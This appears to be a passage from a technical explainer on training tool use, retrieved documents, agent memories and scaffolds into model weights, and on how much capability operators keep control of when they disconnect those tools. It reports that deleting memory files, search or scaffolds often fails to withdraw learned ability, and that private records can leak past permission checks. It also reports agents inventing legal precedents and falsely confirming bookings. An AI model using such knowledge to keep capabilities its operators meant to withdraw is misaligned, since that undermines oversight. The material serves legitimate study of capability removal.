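With text strings, errors grew faster than the formula predicts. Rahmani chose string functions that the model could apply singly with 95.3% accuracy on average, then nested them. If errors were independent, accuracy would be about 79% for five nested functions, but it was 75% for two, 58% for three, 39% for four and 25% for five. With numbers, lists and other data types, the model made no mistakes at a depth of five, though Rahmani tested only ten programs of each type. Rahmani attributes the difference to how text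 is split into tokens. The characters "-." form one token by themselves, but inside "a-.-.b" the tokenizer splits and merges them differently, so the model can fail to find them.

In another test, the model tracked the values of five variables while a program repeatedly shuffled them. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, mainly because the model miscopied the next line of the program, which made everything it wrote afterwards wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line each time, accuracy was still 90% after 128 shuffles. A simple scaffold can supply those lines, so someone who had lost access to an interpreter could use one to restore much of this ability. These results date from February 2026, and newer models can probably follow longer programs, but a small error rate per step still limits the length.

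Much longer runs are possible in a simpler language. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with only 59.5 million parameters to run programs in MicroPy, a small language they designed. The training programs produced records of at most 128 lines, but on test programs written by people, the model got every token right in records of up to 7,552 lines. The longest of these came from multiplying numbers of at most ten binary digits, which a calculator does instantly. The model also relied on software that kept its input under 4,096 tokens by deleting each intermediate calculation once it was finished. Many of the runs would otherwise have become too long for the model's input.

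### Doing the tool's work or getting better at the task

A model that scores well without tools may have learned to do the tool's work, or it may have become good at one kind of question. Comparing SpatialCLI's results across benchmarks helps show which, because its training tasks included questions like those in some benchmarks but not others. The retained shares below are calculated from Zhou and colleagues' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

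| Benchmark | Similar training tasks? | Original model | Trained, with tools | Trained, without tools | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOPASK, moving objects | Yes | 13.3% | 48.5% | 52.3% | 1.11 |
| BOPASK, planning paths | Yes | 25.8% | 55.2% | 54.6% | 0.98 |
| MindCube | Yes | 29.3% | 84.6% | 73.8% | 0.80 |
| MMSI, camera motion | No | 27.0% | 39.2% | 35.1% | 0.66 |
| DA-2K, comparing depths | No | 68.1% | 91.8% | 80.8% | 0.54 |
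| MMSI, camera positions | No | 25.8% | 53.8% | 32.3% | 0.23 |

The share is higher on every benchmark that resembles the training tasks than on any that doesn't, so the 0.80 for MindCube overstates how much of the tools' work the model can do in general. A larger, 27-billion-parameter version kept 0.82 on MindCube but only about 0.11 on camera motion and 0.16 on camera positions.

The DA-2K results are the best evidence that the model learned to do some of the depth tool's work itself. The benchmark's questions ask which of two points is closer to the camera, so they test depth estimation almost entirely, and the depth tool alone raised the original model's score from 68.1% to 91.6%. The trained student gained 12.7 points without using the tool or practising on DA-2K questions. Practice on other spatial tasks could explain part of that gain, and a DA-2K score for the answers-only version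 would show how much.

Zhou and colleagues also tested directly how well the model imitated the tools, by asking it to write their outputs for 1,000 new requests and scoring the results from 0 to 100. For boxes and outlines, the score depends on overlap. For depth, it is 100 × e^(−relative error), so an answer of 3 metres scores about 78 if the tool gives 4 metres. The average rose from 45.6 to 61.6 over the final stage of training, while tool-free accuracy on their own benchmark rose from 40.1% to 74.0%. Some of the rise may come from writing the required format more reliably. After training, the model still imitated the tools only roughly, but well enough to answer most of the benchmark questions.

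Tool-to-Self's gains also extended beyond its training tasks. Some of its training questions came from ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, yet it led its twin there by only 1.6 points. It had larger leads on OCRBench and V*, which were not training sources. Familiarity with the questions does not easily explain this pattern, because the twin had the same kind of training data.

The natural way to test whether a model has learned to do a calculator's work is to give it longer numbers than it trained on. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) report in *Differentiable Exact Learning* that even with special training methods, transformers can add or multiply numbers only two to seven times as long as those they trained on, and that their accuracy then drops quickly. A model that had learned the procedure itself would not have such a limit.

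Papazov and colleagues show that a neural network can learn an exact procedure for arithmetic. They trained small networks that read and write one cell of a grid at a time, much as a child does long addition on squared paper. After 250 demonstrations of decimal addition with numbers of up to three digits, the network correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest they tested. They also converted trained networks into explicit rule tables and proved that these carry out the arithmetic exactly. But the networks learned from every step of the procedure rather than from finished answers, and they need a grid to write on, which is outside the weights but which anyone could supply.

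How much an imperfect copy of a tool matters depends on the task. If a model gets one digit wrong when multiplying two 50-digit numbers, a user who needs the exact product still needs a calculator. But a robot can pick up the farther of two objects without a depth tool even if the model's distance estimates are off by a quarter, as long as the model ranks the objects correctly. Removing a vision tool is therefore likely to restrict a trained model less than removing a calculator or an interpreter.

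## Training retrieved knowledge into weights

Removing a model's search engine should remove the information it supplied, unless a developer has already trained the same information into the weights. Developers have an ordinary reason to do this, since a model that has learned the contents of a company's manuals doesn't need to find and reread them for every question.

The usual method is context distillation, a form of self-distillation in which only the teacher sees extra text, such as a document, a hint or a record of past attempts.

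### Following one fact into the weights

Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, used this method to teach a 4-billion-parameter model the contents of an internal memo from a fictional company. With x as the question, C as the memo and y₁, y₂, … as the tokens of an answer, training lowers the average over all positions n of

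KL( teacher(· | x, C, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ‖ student(· | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. Only the teacher's input includes the memo.

Suppose the memo names Priya Nair as head of marketing, and the question is who leads the marketing team. The teacher gives "Priya" a probability of 0.95, and the student, which has never seen the name, gives it 0.001. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence is

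0.95 × ln(0.95/0.001) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.999) ≈ 6.4.

Once training has raised the student's probability to 0.9, the divergence is about 0.02. The student will then probably name her when asked a closed-book question, one without the memo in the prompt. A good test uses new wording, because the student may have learned only how to answer one particular sentence. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) goes further than rewording. It trains a model on articles about natural disasters in 2025 and tests it with indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

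Training depends on which model writes the answers. A student without the memo might begin with a general description of what marketing teams do, which leaves even a teacher with the memo little to correct afterward. On chemistry questions, Talaei and colleagues found that the teacher's predictions differed from student-written answers 3.3 times as much in the first quarter of the answer as in the last. In their method, the student writes the answer, but the teacher supplies any token where their predictions differ strongly. This method matched ordinary on-policy distillation with 38% fewer training tokens on the disaster articles and 69% fewer on chemistry.

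The method also did less damage to other abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 34.2% to 73.5% on the chemistry questions, while its average on six general benchmarks fell by 1.4 points. Training on answers written entirely by the teacher lowered that average by 6.6 points, mostly because the model became worse at following instructions.

### Training hints into an agent

Context distillation can also move working instructions into the weights. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-3.1-70B agent that writes Python to call its tools. They used two benchmarks, ToolQA, which has questions about databases covering flights, holiday rentals, academic papers and other subjects, and OfficeBench, which has tasks involving email, calendars and spreadsheets.

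One ToolQA question asks which institutions took part in a study. The agent collected an institution for every author and listed some of them twice. People then wrote a hint telling the agent to remove duplicates, and with the hint in its prompt, it wrote code that kept each name once. The student model learned to match the hinted agent's reasoning and code, usually without seeing the hint. The experimenters left each part of the initial hints in the student's prompt one time in ten so that it would not start ignoring prompts.

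The untrained agent solved 66.1% of ToolQA tasks and 17.2% of OfficeBench tasks when given only the documentation for the relevant tools. Adding hints for the task at hand raised these scores to 96.9% and 89.1%. After one round of training, the agent scored 91.8% and 82.8% without hints or documentation, retaining about 83% and 91% of the hints' improvement over the documentation-only scores. Two more rounds, using a few dozen hints aimed at its remaining mistakes, raised its scores to 97.9% and 90.3%.

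Practice probably accounts for some of this, since the ToolQA test questions follow templates that also appear in training. In a separate experiment, Alakuijala and colleagues held some templates out of training, and the trained agent scored 86.4% on those, compared with 74.7% for an untrained agent with the hints for every task in its prompt.

The databases and office programs stayed connected throughout. If an operator deletes the hints after training, the agent loses very little, but disconnecting the flight database still stops it from looking up flights.

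*Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* (2025) applies the same idea to hints extracted automatically from an agent's failures. With the hints removed, trained agents completed 91% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, compared with 79% for the baseline. The result comes from one training run and covers only environments used in training.

### Learning from past attempts

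An agent can also write its own instructions by trying a task several times and reading the record of earlier attempts. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) use the term "experience distillation" for training such records into the weights. In their 749 software-engineering tasks, an agent receives a problem description and the code, then edits files and runs tests. The agent solved 5.3% of the tasks without a record of earlier attempts and 76.4% with one.

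Running the teacher through every task again would be expensive, so the method reuses the recorded attempts. At each step t, the teacher reads the history hₜ up to that point and a condensed version of the whole record τ, including what happened later. It writes the action a′ₜ that it would take next, but nobody runs that action. In its simplest form, the method trains the student to lower

loss = − Σₜ log p(a′ₜ | hₜ), where the teacher draws a′ₜ from p₀(· | hₜ, τ).

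Suppose the agent spent an hour editing the wrong file before finding the bug. The teacher, which has the record of that hour, would open the right file at the start, and the student learns to do the same without seeing the record.

After training, the agent solved 51.4% of the tasks with the record removed. The retained share is

(51.4 − 5.3) ÷ (76.4 − 5.3) = 46.1 ÷ 71.1 ≈ 0.65.

The share was 0.93 on six text-adventure games. Training directly on the recorded attempts, including all their mistakes, brought the software agent to only 8.0%.

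These are the same tasks that the records describe, so the agent may simply remember where each bug was. On 494 tasks absent from the records, training raised its success rate from 4.6% to 8.8%, a gain of 4.2 points, compared with 46.1 on the recorded tasks. The smaller gain was about the same whether or not the agent had trained on other tasks from the same code repositories or software libraries. It looks like a general improvement in skill, while most of the additional gain on the recorded tasks seems specific to those tasks.

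After experience distillation, an operator who deletes an agent's memory files to withdraw what it has learned removes only about a third of the files' benefit on the tasks they cover. Distillation can also be repeated. In another experiment on the games, Gou and colleagues cleared the records after each of five rounds of attempts and training, and the average score still rose from 7.1 to 47.0.

On two of the games, on-policy distillation retained only 0.09 and 0.004 of the benefit, while training on the teacher's choices retained 0.97 and 0.98. A student without the record rarely makes the winning moves, so the teacher's feedback rarely reinforces them. But on the disaster articles, on-policy distillation ended up doing better than training on the teacher's answers, perhaps because a short factual answer is easier to correct than a long series of moves.

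### Documents as adapters

A developer can keep a document's content separate from the rest of the model by training it into a LoRA adapter. *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation* (Caccia, Ansell and colleagues, 2025) trains one adapter, called a knowledge module, for each document. A student model with the module learns to match the output probabilities and internal activations of a teacher model that has the document in its prompt.

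They tested Llama-3.1-8B on QuALITY, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions about documents of around 5,000 tokens. They also trained a second adapter on questions about other documents, which gives the model practice at the task but no knowledge of the documents in the test.

| What the model has | Accuracy without practice | Accuracy with practice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither passages nor module | 27.8% | 39.3% |
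| Retrieved passages | 41.0% | 62.2% |
| Knowledge module | 39.0% | 59.1% |
| Passages and module | 41.1% | 66.3% |

The top row shows the score on documents absent from training. Without practice, this score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With practice held constant, retrieval adds 22.9 points and the module adds 19.8, or about 86% of retrieval's gain.

Ordinary next-token training on the document's text produced a module that scored 27.0%, no better than with no document. A model can therefore be trained on a document and still be unable to answer questions about it. The successful modules were trained on summaries and question-and-answer pairs that the model had generated from the document.

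*Data Quality over Capacity* (Figuerola Hurtado, 2026) trained a single adapter for a small Gemma 4 model to store the content of 15 documents. With the adapter, the model correctly answered 84.2% of new questions about the documents without retrieval. Without it, the model scored about 0% with no documents, 58.9% with keyword search and 65.6% when given the right passage. The comparison is biased towards the adapter because the scoring favours short answers like those it was trained to write. Each figure comes from one training run.

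Larger collections were harder to absorb. A fixed-size adapter's score fell from 71% on 25 documents to 50% on 50 documents. An adapter four times as large reached 62% on 99 documents, and 68% after Figuerola Hurtado shortened the answers in the older training data. This is consistent with limits on how many facts a given number of parameters can store.

*Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes training an adapter for each document in advance, then loading the adapters for the relevant documents instead of pasting their text into the prompt. The knowledge is stored in the adapters' weights, separate from the base model. An operator can therefore withhold the adapters much as they would withhold the documents, as long as nobody has merged them into the base model.

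### Using the model as its own search engine

Pretraining has put a large amount of public text into a model's weights, so a developer may be able to replace search without adding any documents. In *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a search query, writes its own search results, and then answers. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and the right format. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks. The last column shows the best of three settings with different amounts of real search.

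| Model | Untrained, no search | Trained, no search | Trained, search restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.7% | 35.2% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% | 43.1% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.7% | 26.0% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 30.2% | 47.9% |

Disconnecting search does not lower the larger Llama model's score, partly because the model has trouble using outside information. The larger Qwen model loses 17.7 points, and its retained share is (30.2 − 17.4) ÷ (47.9 − 17.4) ≈ 0.42. How much ability an operator can withdraw by disconnecting the same search engine therefore depends heavily on the model.

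Writing imaginary search results explains only part of the improvement. Training the larger Llama model to reason without them still raised its score from 25.0% to 38.6%, which is most of the gain. Fan and colleagues note that the models' knowledge stays fixed, so training can only improve recall of what they learned in pretraining. The benchmarks suit this approach because they date from 2022 or earlier and draw largely on Wikipedia. None of these scores measures accuracy on facts absent from the training data.

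On the Bamboogle benchmark, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.2% of questions correctly at least once in 1,024 tries, two and a half times its single-attempt score. Picking the most common answer helped very little, so repeated attempts mainly benefit users who can check answers some other way.

Models trained with *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) still search Google at test time. During training, a second language model imitates the search engine, which avoids paying for hundreds of thousands of real searches. This second model is given the question and the correct answer, so it can write either helpful or misleading documents. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 40.9% on average, against 39.5% for one trained with a real search engine and 27.2% for one trained to answer from memory. The paper reports no score for the model with Google disconnected, so the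 results show a cheaper way to teach searching but not how much knowledge the model absorbed.

*R1-Searcher++* (2025) aims to make later searches unnecessary. Whenever a model answers correctly using retrieved documents, a second model rewrites the solution as if the information had come from memory, and the first model trains on the rewritten version. Facts that the search tool returns during training can therefore end up in the weights.

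### Stable facts and changing facts

A model that has learned a fixed fact, such as the year a treaty was signed, never needs to search for it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measures how often models can answer questions without search on BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to require long web searches. One model answered 44.5% of the questions with no tools and four attempts at each.

*LiveBrowseComp* then introduces 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored between 28.0% and 43.2%. People using web search solved 30% of the old questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions aren't simply harder. However, the benchmark leaves out widely reported events, and a frequently updated model might have some of those in its weights.

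Removing search cuts off almost all of a model's access to obscure recent facts, but much less of its access to old ones. A developer can train this month's facts into the weights, but they go out of date. A model that learned a share price in November will still give the November price in December, unless someone retrains it or reconnects the search tool.

Leaving the search engine connected but hiding the useful documents can appear to remove more of a model's ability than disconnecting it. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this on a fixed collection of documents, and six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. Fruitless searches apparently led the models away from answers they could give without searching. The models still have the knowledge, because anyone can restore the higher score by turning the search tool off.

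A model without search may also guess at facts it doesn't have. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a closed-book test of whether models recall facts correctly and admit when they can't. The test's 6,000 questions cover six fields, including law, health and software engineering. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces one question, which asks for the year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase.

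*AA-Omniscience* reports that models often give confident wrong answers when they are uncertain. Disconnecting search can therefore affect two models differently even if they know the same facts. Suppose neither can answer a particular set of 100 questions from memory. If, without search, one model answers 60 wrongly and declines the rest, while the other answers only 5 wrongly, the first will give its users far more false information.

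A developer who wants a model to keep relying on search can leave even stable facts out of its weights from the start. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trains small models on anonymized text. On LAMA, a closed-book test of facts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.9%, compared with 34.7% for one trained on ordinary text.

### Access-controlled records

A hospital's patient files or a bank's customer accounts don't appear in public training text, so disconnecting the database normally leaves a model unable to answer questions about them, unless someone has trained the model on those records. A model trained on an internal memo can answer questions about it without using the document store, so the store's permission checks don't apply to those answers. Anyone allowed to query the model can ask about the memo, including people who were never allowed to open it.

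Such copying can happen by accident. A customer-service agent's past attempts contain the account details it looked up, and experience distillation could train some of those details into the weights. A method like *R1-Searcher++* would do this by design if its search tool covered private files. Ordinary agent distillation carries less risk because it masks the database's replies, so the agent is not trained directly to reproduce them.

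Separate adapters can preserve some of the original control. Caccia and colleagues suggest limiting each document's module to users who have permission to read that document. This works only if the operator checks permissions before loading a module and never trains a single module on documents with different access rules. An operator who relies on disconnecting a private database to withdraw access therefore needs to know which of the database's records appeared in training data, including in logs from agents that used the database.

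## Distilling a scaffold and then removing it

A scaffold often gives the model procedure rather than new facts. It specifies what to check first, which step comes next and when the work is finished. Its instructions and tool descriptions take up tokens in every prompt. In one *Harness-Zero* test on spreadsheet tasks, a small model with a specialized scaffold read about 516,000 tokens per task. After training had moved much of the procedure into its weights, it read 222,000.

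The model in that test, Qwen3.5-9B, worked under two kinds of scaffold. The minimal kind gave it a short prompt and a single tool for running commands in Bash, the standard Linux command line. The specialized kind added more tools, written instructions, notes on common mistakes, and checks that could stop the model from finishing too early. Another model built a specialized scaffold for each of three kinds of task: editing spreadsheets, operating simulated apps, and predicting which starting materials react to form a given molecule. It built them by studying Qwen3.5-9B's failures over three rounds.

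*Harness-Zero* uses a reviewer agent to turn the specialized scaffold's guidance into ordinary Bash commands while the student works. A developer could instead train on recordings of the model working under the specialized scaffold, but those recordings contain calls to tools that the minimal scaffold doesn't have.

### One correction

Suppose a task asks the student to fill cells B3 to B40 of a workbook, and the user has already filled in the first few as examples. Models often overwrite the examples. When the model tries to finish, software in the specialized scaffold compares the edited workbook with the original and blocks the model from finishing if an example has changed.

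When the experimenters collect training data, the student works under the minimal scaffold, which has no such check. A reviewer running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reads each of the student's responses before it takes effect and either passes or replaces it. The reviewer can consult an adapted copy of the specialized scaffold's guidance, but it can't open the student's files or see the correct answer.

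Suppose the student says that the workbook is done. The reviewer finds no comparison of the two workbooks in the record so far, so it replaces the student's message with one written as if by the student, which creates a short Python script to compare the cells and runs it in Bash. The output shows that B4 has changed. The student reads this and proposes its own next step, such as restoring the cell.

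The record leaves out the student's rejected announcement and the reviewer's private notes. The student then trains on every response that took effect, whether the student or the reviewer wrote it. After training, the student tends to write out the steps of a check that software used to enforce.

The reviewer wrote about 13% of the training tokens for the app tasks, half for the spreadsheets and 94% for the chemistry.

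### Scores with the specialized scaffold gone

After training, the experimenters removed the reviewer and the specialized scaffold and tested the student under the minimal one.

| Model and scaffold | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, minimal | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Untrained, specialized | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Trained separately for each task type, minimal | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |
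| Trained on all three together, minimal | 47.0% | 39.3% | 21.0% | 35.8% |

The retained share for the separately trained models is

(44.3 − 23.3) ÷ (41.7 − 23.3) = 21.0 ÷ 18.4 ≈ 1.14.

That figure comes from three different models. For the single model trained on everything, which is closer to what a company would deploy, the share is 12.5 ÷ 18.4 ≈ 0.68.

The test sets were small, with 100 spreadsheet tasks, 100 molecules and 56 groups of app tasks, so the trained models' 2.6-point lead over the scaffolded model could be due to chance, but their 21-point gain over the unscaffolded model is much too large to be. Two more training runs on the spreadsheet tasks gave similar results, 43.0% and 49.0%. *Harness-Zero* does not report how the trained models perform with the specialized scaffold restored, so the scaffold may still improve their results.

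The student kept access to Bash throughout. The specialized chemistry scaffold had dedicated tools for proposing and checking starting materials, and the student learned to do some of their work by writing Python that calls RDKit, a standard chemistry package. Training moved control flow and know-how into the weights, but the student still needs Bash to carry out the work. Deleting the dedicated chemistry tools therefore removes less of the agent's ability than it did before training, but disconnecting Bash would still stop it from editing a workbook or running RDKit.

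The experimenters tracked 28 behaviours, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it. They measured each one on tasks where the untrained model had shown it only under the specialized scaffold. Averaged over the behaviours, the trained models showed them on 82.3% of those tasks. By task type, the averages were about 85% for spreadsheets, 90% for chemistry and 58% for apps.

These averages don't match the scores. The chemistry student recovered 90% of the behaviours but only 69% of the scaffold's gain in accuracy. It checked its structures with RDKit on all 60 relevant tasks, but a student can check a structure without knowing which reaction would produce it. The scaffold also supplied a curated library of reactions, and *Harness-Zero* attributes the shortfall to the student's lack of such knowledge. On the app tasks, the student beat the scaffolded model although it picked up fewer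 of the scaffold's habits. For example, it fetched every page of a long list on only 21 of 53 tasks.

### What the reviewer's guidance added

The experimenters also trained students on other kinds of records and tested them all under the minimal scaffold.

| Training records | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% |
| The student's own successful runs | 31.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
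| GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs | 20.0% | 32.1% | 12.0% |
| Runs reviewed without the scaffold's guidance | 28.0% | 48.2% | 11.0% |
| Runs reviewed with the guidance | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% |

Training the student on its own successes controls for practice, and it explains the odd result with apps. Practice alone added 23.2 of the 32.1 points gained there, so the scaffold's guidance can account for only about 9. On spreadsheets and chemistry, practice alone and GPT-5.6 Sol's help without the guidance each added almost nothing. The gains on those tasks depended on a strong model applying the specialized scaffold's instructions to the student's own work.

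Copying GPT-5.6 Sol directly made the student worse at spreadsheets. Students trained this way got stuck repeating the same command at least five times in 13% of spreadsheet runs and 21% of app runs. For students trained on guided corrections, this happened in 0% of spreadsheet runs and 1.2% of app runs. Few of the examples copied from GPT-5.6 Sol show how to recover from a weak model's mistakes, which is also true of other fixed recordings of a strong teacher.

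Giving the reviewer the correct answers didn't help much either. On the chemistry tasks, 98.6% of the training runs with the answers ended correctly, but the student scored 15%. With the scaffold's guidance and no answers, the student scored 30%, even though only 59.4% of the training runs ended correctly. A reviewer given the answer can steer a run towards it by shortcuts, which don't help the student with a new molecule.

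### Flowcharts for customer service

Many companies run customer-service agents from a flowchart. A program called an orchestrator keeps track of the current step and gives the model instructions for that step at every turn. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow such flowcharts without an orchestrator.

In their travel-booking flowchart, the agent greets the customer, asks about dates and budget, checks whether it has enough information, and presents options. The customer may accept, ask for alternatives or give up. To make one training conversation, the researchers chose a route through the 14 steps and invented a customer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the dialogue turn by turn, with the instructions for each step in its prompt. The student was trained only on the finished dialogue.

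They also trained models on two flowcharts, one for Zoom technical support and one for insurance claims. The insurance flowchart has 55 steps and 2,381 possible routes, not counting loops. The student trained on 2,700 conversations, an average of just over one per route, so its training data couldn't have covered every route many times.

For travel booking, Dennis and colleagues compared a trained 3-billion-parameter model with an untrained version of the same model run under an orchestrator. A judge scored 200 conversations from each on five criteria, using a scale of 1 to 5. The trained model averaged 4.11 for completing the task, and the orchestrated one averaged 3.93. The trained model also scored higher on consistency, handling unexpected requests and naturalness. Its lead in using the customer's details correctly was too small to be reliable. It failed in 11 conversations, compared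 with 9 for the orchestrated model.

This comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of moving the procedure into the weights, though Dennis and colleagues present it that way. Only the trained model had learned from 1,912 conversations written by a much stronger model, so better dialogue could account for its lead. A fair comparison would also run the trained model under the orchestrator. The retained share can't be calculated because there is no score for the untrained model without an orchestrator.

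The Zoom and insurance students, with 8 billion parameters each, scored 87 to 98% as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the entire flowchart in its prompt. These percentages slightly overstate the students' performance because the scale starts at 1. The lowest is for accuracy on Zoom support, where the student scored 4.26 and Claude 4.92. If the scale started at 0, the student's 87% would be 83%. Claude under an orchestrator also scored well above the student, at 4.75. Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap to the student's weaker general knowledge, which fits the limits on how many facts a small model can store.

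Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training conversations, played the customers and judged the results, so it may have favoured students that wrote as it does. Dennis and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 score the conversations again. Across all three flowcharts, GPT-4.1 gave the students 83 to 99% of the score it gave Claude with the full flowchart, and the 8-billion-parameter students 87 to 99%. It was less favourable to the students when comparing them with Claude under an orchestrator. For completing insurance claims, Claude had given the student 4.47 and the orchestrated system 4.42, while GPT-4.1 gave them 4.16 and 4.64.

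An agent can score highly for following a procedure and still get the content wrong. In one travel conversation, the trained agent suggests visiting Kyoto for the Gion Festival in "late May/early June", although the festival takes place in July. It later tells the customer that the trip is confirmed. The agent had learned when to announce a booking, but the experiment didn't connect it to a booking system. The judge still gave the conversation full marks for task success and naturalness.

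The trained models cost 128 to 462 times less per conversation than Claude with the flowchart in its prompt, which gives companies a strong reason to adopt the method. However, a company can change an orchestrated agent's instructions at once by editing the flowchart, while a trained model keeps following the old procedure until someone retrains it, which Dennis and colleagues estimate takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight GPUs.

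They adjusted every weight in their models. Their companion study had found that LoRA adapters with ranks from 16 to 128 fell far short of full training on such procedures. *Harness-Zero* got its results with a rank-32 adapter, so low-rank training can capture at least some procedures. It did not try full training, which might have done better. Whether an adapter is enough matters to operators because they can unload it.

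### Plans, debates and temporary advice

Three other methods remove different kinds of scaffold. *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) removes short programs that call the model twice for each question. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin et al., 2026) replaces a debate among five copies of a model with a single model. *PATS* (Shi, Ma et al., 2026) removes written advice that the agent receives only during training.

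| Study | Removed after training | Still available | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Planning or case-comparison program, with its store of past cases | The question | Predicting criminal charges: 55.3 alone, 60.2 with the program, 69.5 after training and removal |
| *AgentArk* | The other debaters | The question | Average gain of 4.8%, slightly below the full debate |
| Shi and colleagues | Written advice | The environment, and search where the task uses it | Simulated household tasks, 7-billion-parameter model: 89.3% without the advice, 90.0% with it |

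Zhao and colleagues' case-comparison program finds similar cases with known answers, and the model drafts an answer. The program then fetches cases that support the draft and cases that support a different answer, and the model chooses its final answer. The student learns by on-policy self-distillation from a frozen copy of the original model, and only this teacher sees what the program assembled.

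Another task, besides criminal charges, was naming the type of a chemical reaction. Accuracy was 30.1% without the program, 79.0% with it, and 90.8% after the model was trained and the program removed. But ordinary reinforcement learning, which never used the program, reached 90.0%, so practice can explain almost the entire gain. The evidence that the model absorbed the program is stronger on criminal charges, where reinforcement learning reached only 62.4. All these figures are each method's best test result at any point in training, so they are probably a little high.

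Restoring the program after training lowered the reaction score to 83.6% and the charge score to 68.4. In one legal case, a man died of a heart attack brought on by a fight, and the correct charge was negligent homicide. Without the program, the trained model named both negligent homicide and intentional injury. With the program restored, it read five similar cases, all involving intentional injury, and dropped the correct charge.

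The trained model had also learned to cite precedents, and did so in 39 of 40 sampled answers about criminal charges, though it had no cases to consult. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it had learned the form of the reasoning but not the contents of the case store. The model that labelled these answers recorded whether they cited a case but not whether the case was real, so removing the program may have left a model that argues from invented precedents.

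The other program first writes a plan for a mathematics problem and then solves it. Given eight attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 69.5% of competition problems without the program and 69.1% with it. The untrained model had only one attempt at each, so these scores aren't enough to calculate what share of the program's benefit the trained model retained without it.

The gains behind *AgentArk*'s average vary widely. In one comparison on school-level word problems, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 51.1% to 63.1%, but Qwen3-8B improved only from 88.2% to 89.1%. Both learned from debates among copies of the larger Qwen3-32B, so part of the gain may come from the teacher's size. Qwen3-8B gained at most 0.3 points when it learned from debates among copies of itself. It already answered 88% of the questions correctly, so there may have been little left to learn from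 the debates.

Shi and colleagues change the advice as the agent learns. The agent tries each task eight times, and another model compares the successes with the failures. That model writes more advice for kinds of tasks where the agent rarely succeeds, revises it as success becomes more common, and cuts it back once the agent succeeds reliably. After this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent completed 80.7% of the household tasks without the advice, compared with 73.6% for an agent that had the same preparation but no advice during reinforcement learning.

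### When the gain stays with the scaffold

Training can also leave agents dependent on their scaffold. *Harness-Zero* reports two findings from *What Does Multi-Harness RL Learn?* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents. Changing the scaffold at test time affected performance more than changing the training method did. Training with feedback from several scaffolds also did not improve the agents' performance under a minimal scaffold they had not trained with.

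An experiment in *Harness-Zero* shows how severe this dependence can be. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 62% of the chemistry training tasks with the specialized scaffold. A student trained on those runs scored 3% under the minimal scaffold, down from 12% before training. It kept calling the specialized tools, which no longer existed, and many of its runs ran out of turns. The Countdown model trained with a calculator failed in much the same way. Such a score isn't good evidence that the student can't do the task, because someone might restore much of its performance by recreating the missing tools under the same names.

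Agents can also become dependent on written advice. Shi and colleagues tested SkillRL, a method that gives an agent a library of advice during training and normally during use as well. On the household tasks, the 1.5-billion-parameter SkillRL agent scored 71.9% with the library and 47.4% without it, while an agent trained by plain reinforcement learning with no advice scored 67.9%. The larger SkillRL agent's score dropped less when the library was removed, from 91.4% to 84.8%. On an online-shopping benchmark, removing the library lowered the larger agent's score by 2 points, and the smaller agent's results varied too much between runs to interpret.

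In an early experiment with fixed advice, Shi and colleagues' own agent solved 23.0% of tasks without the advice and 34.4% with it. An agent trained without advice solved 17.7%. Training with advice can therefore improve an agent's performance alone while leaving it partly dependent on the advice. The tasks came from only two game files, so these figures are weak evidence about household tasks in general.

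The form of the training records helps explain why some students manage without their scaffold. *Harness-Zero*'s successful students trained on actions that the reviewer had already expressed as Bash commands, and they had Bash in the test. The student that scored 3% had trained on actions it could no longer take. A developer who plans to remove a scaffold can avoid this problem by rewriting the records first, but one who expects to keep it has little reason to do so.

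Untrained models also perform worse in some scaffolds than in others. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 23.3% in the minimal scaffold but 15.9% in Claude Code, a much more elaborate scaffold made for coding. A low score after a change of scaffold may therefore mean that the new scaffold doesn't suit the model.

### Why the proof about search doesn't rule these results out

If the separation theorem's assumption holds, a student that reasons only briefly can't match a route-finding scaffold on every map. The Branching student retained only about 40% of its scaffold's gain. *Harness-Zero*'s higher figure is compatible with both results, because its students had something easier to learn and more help while working.

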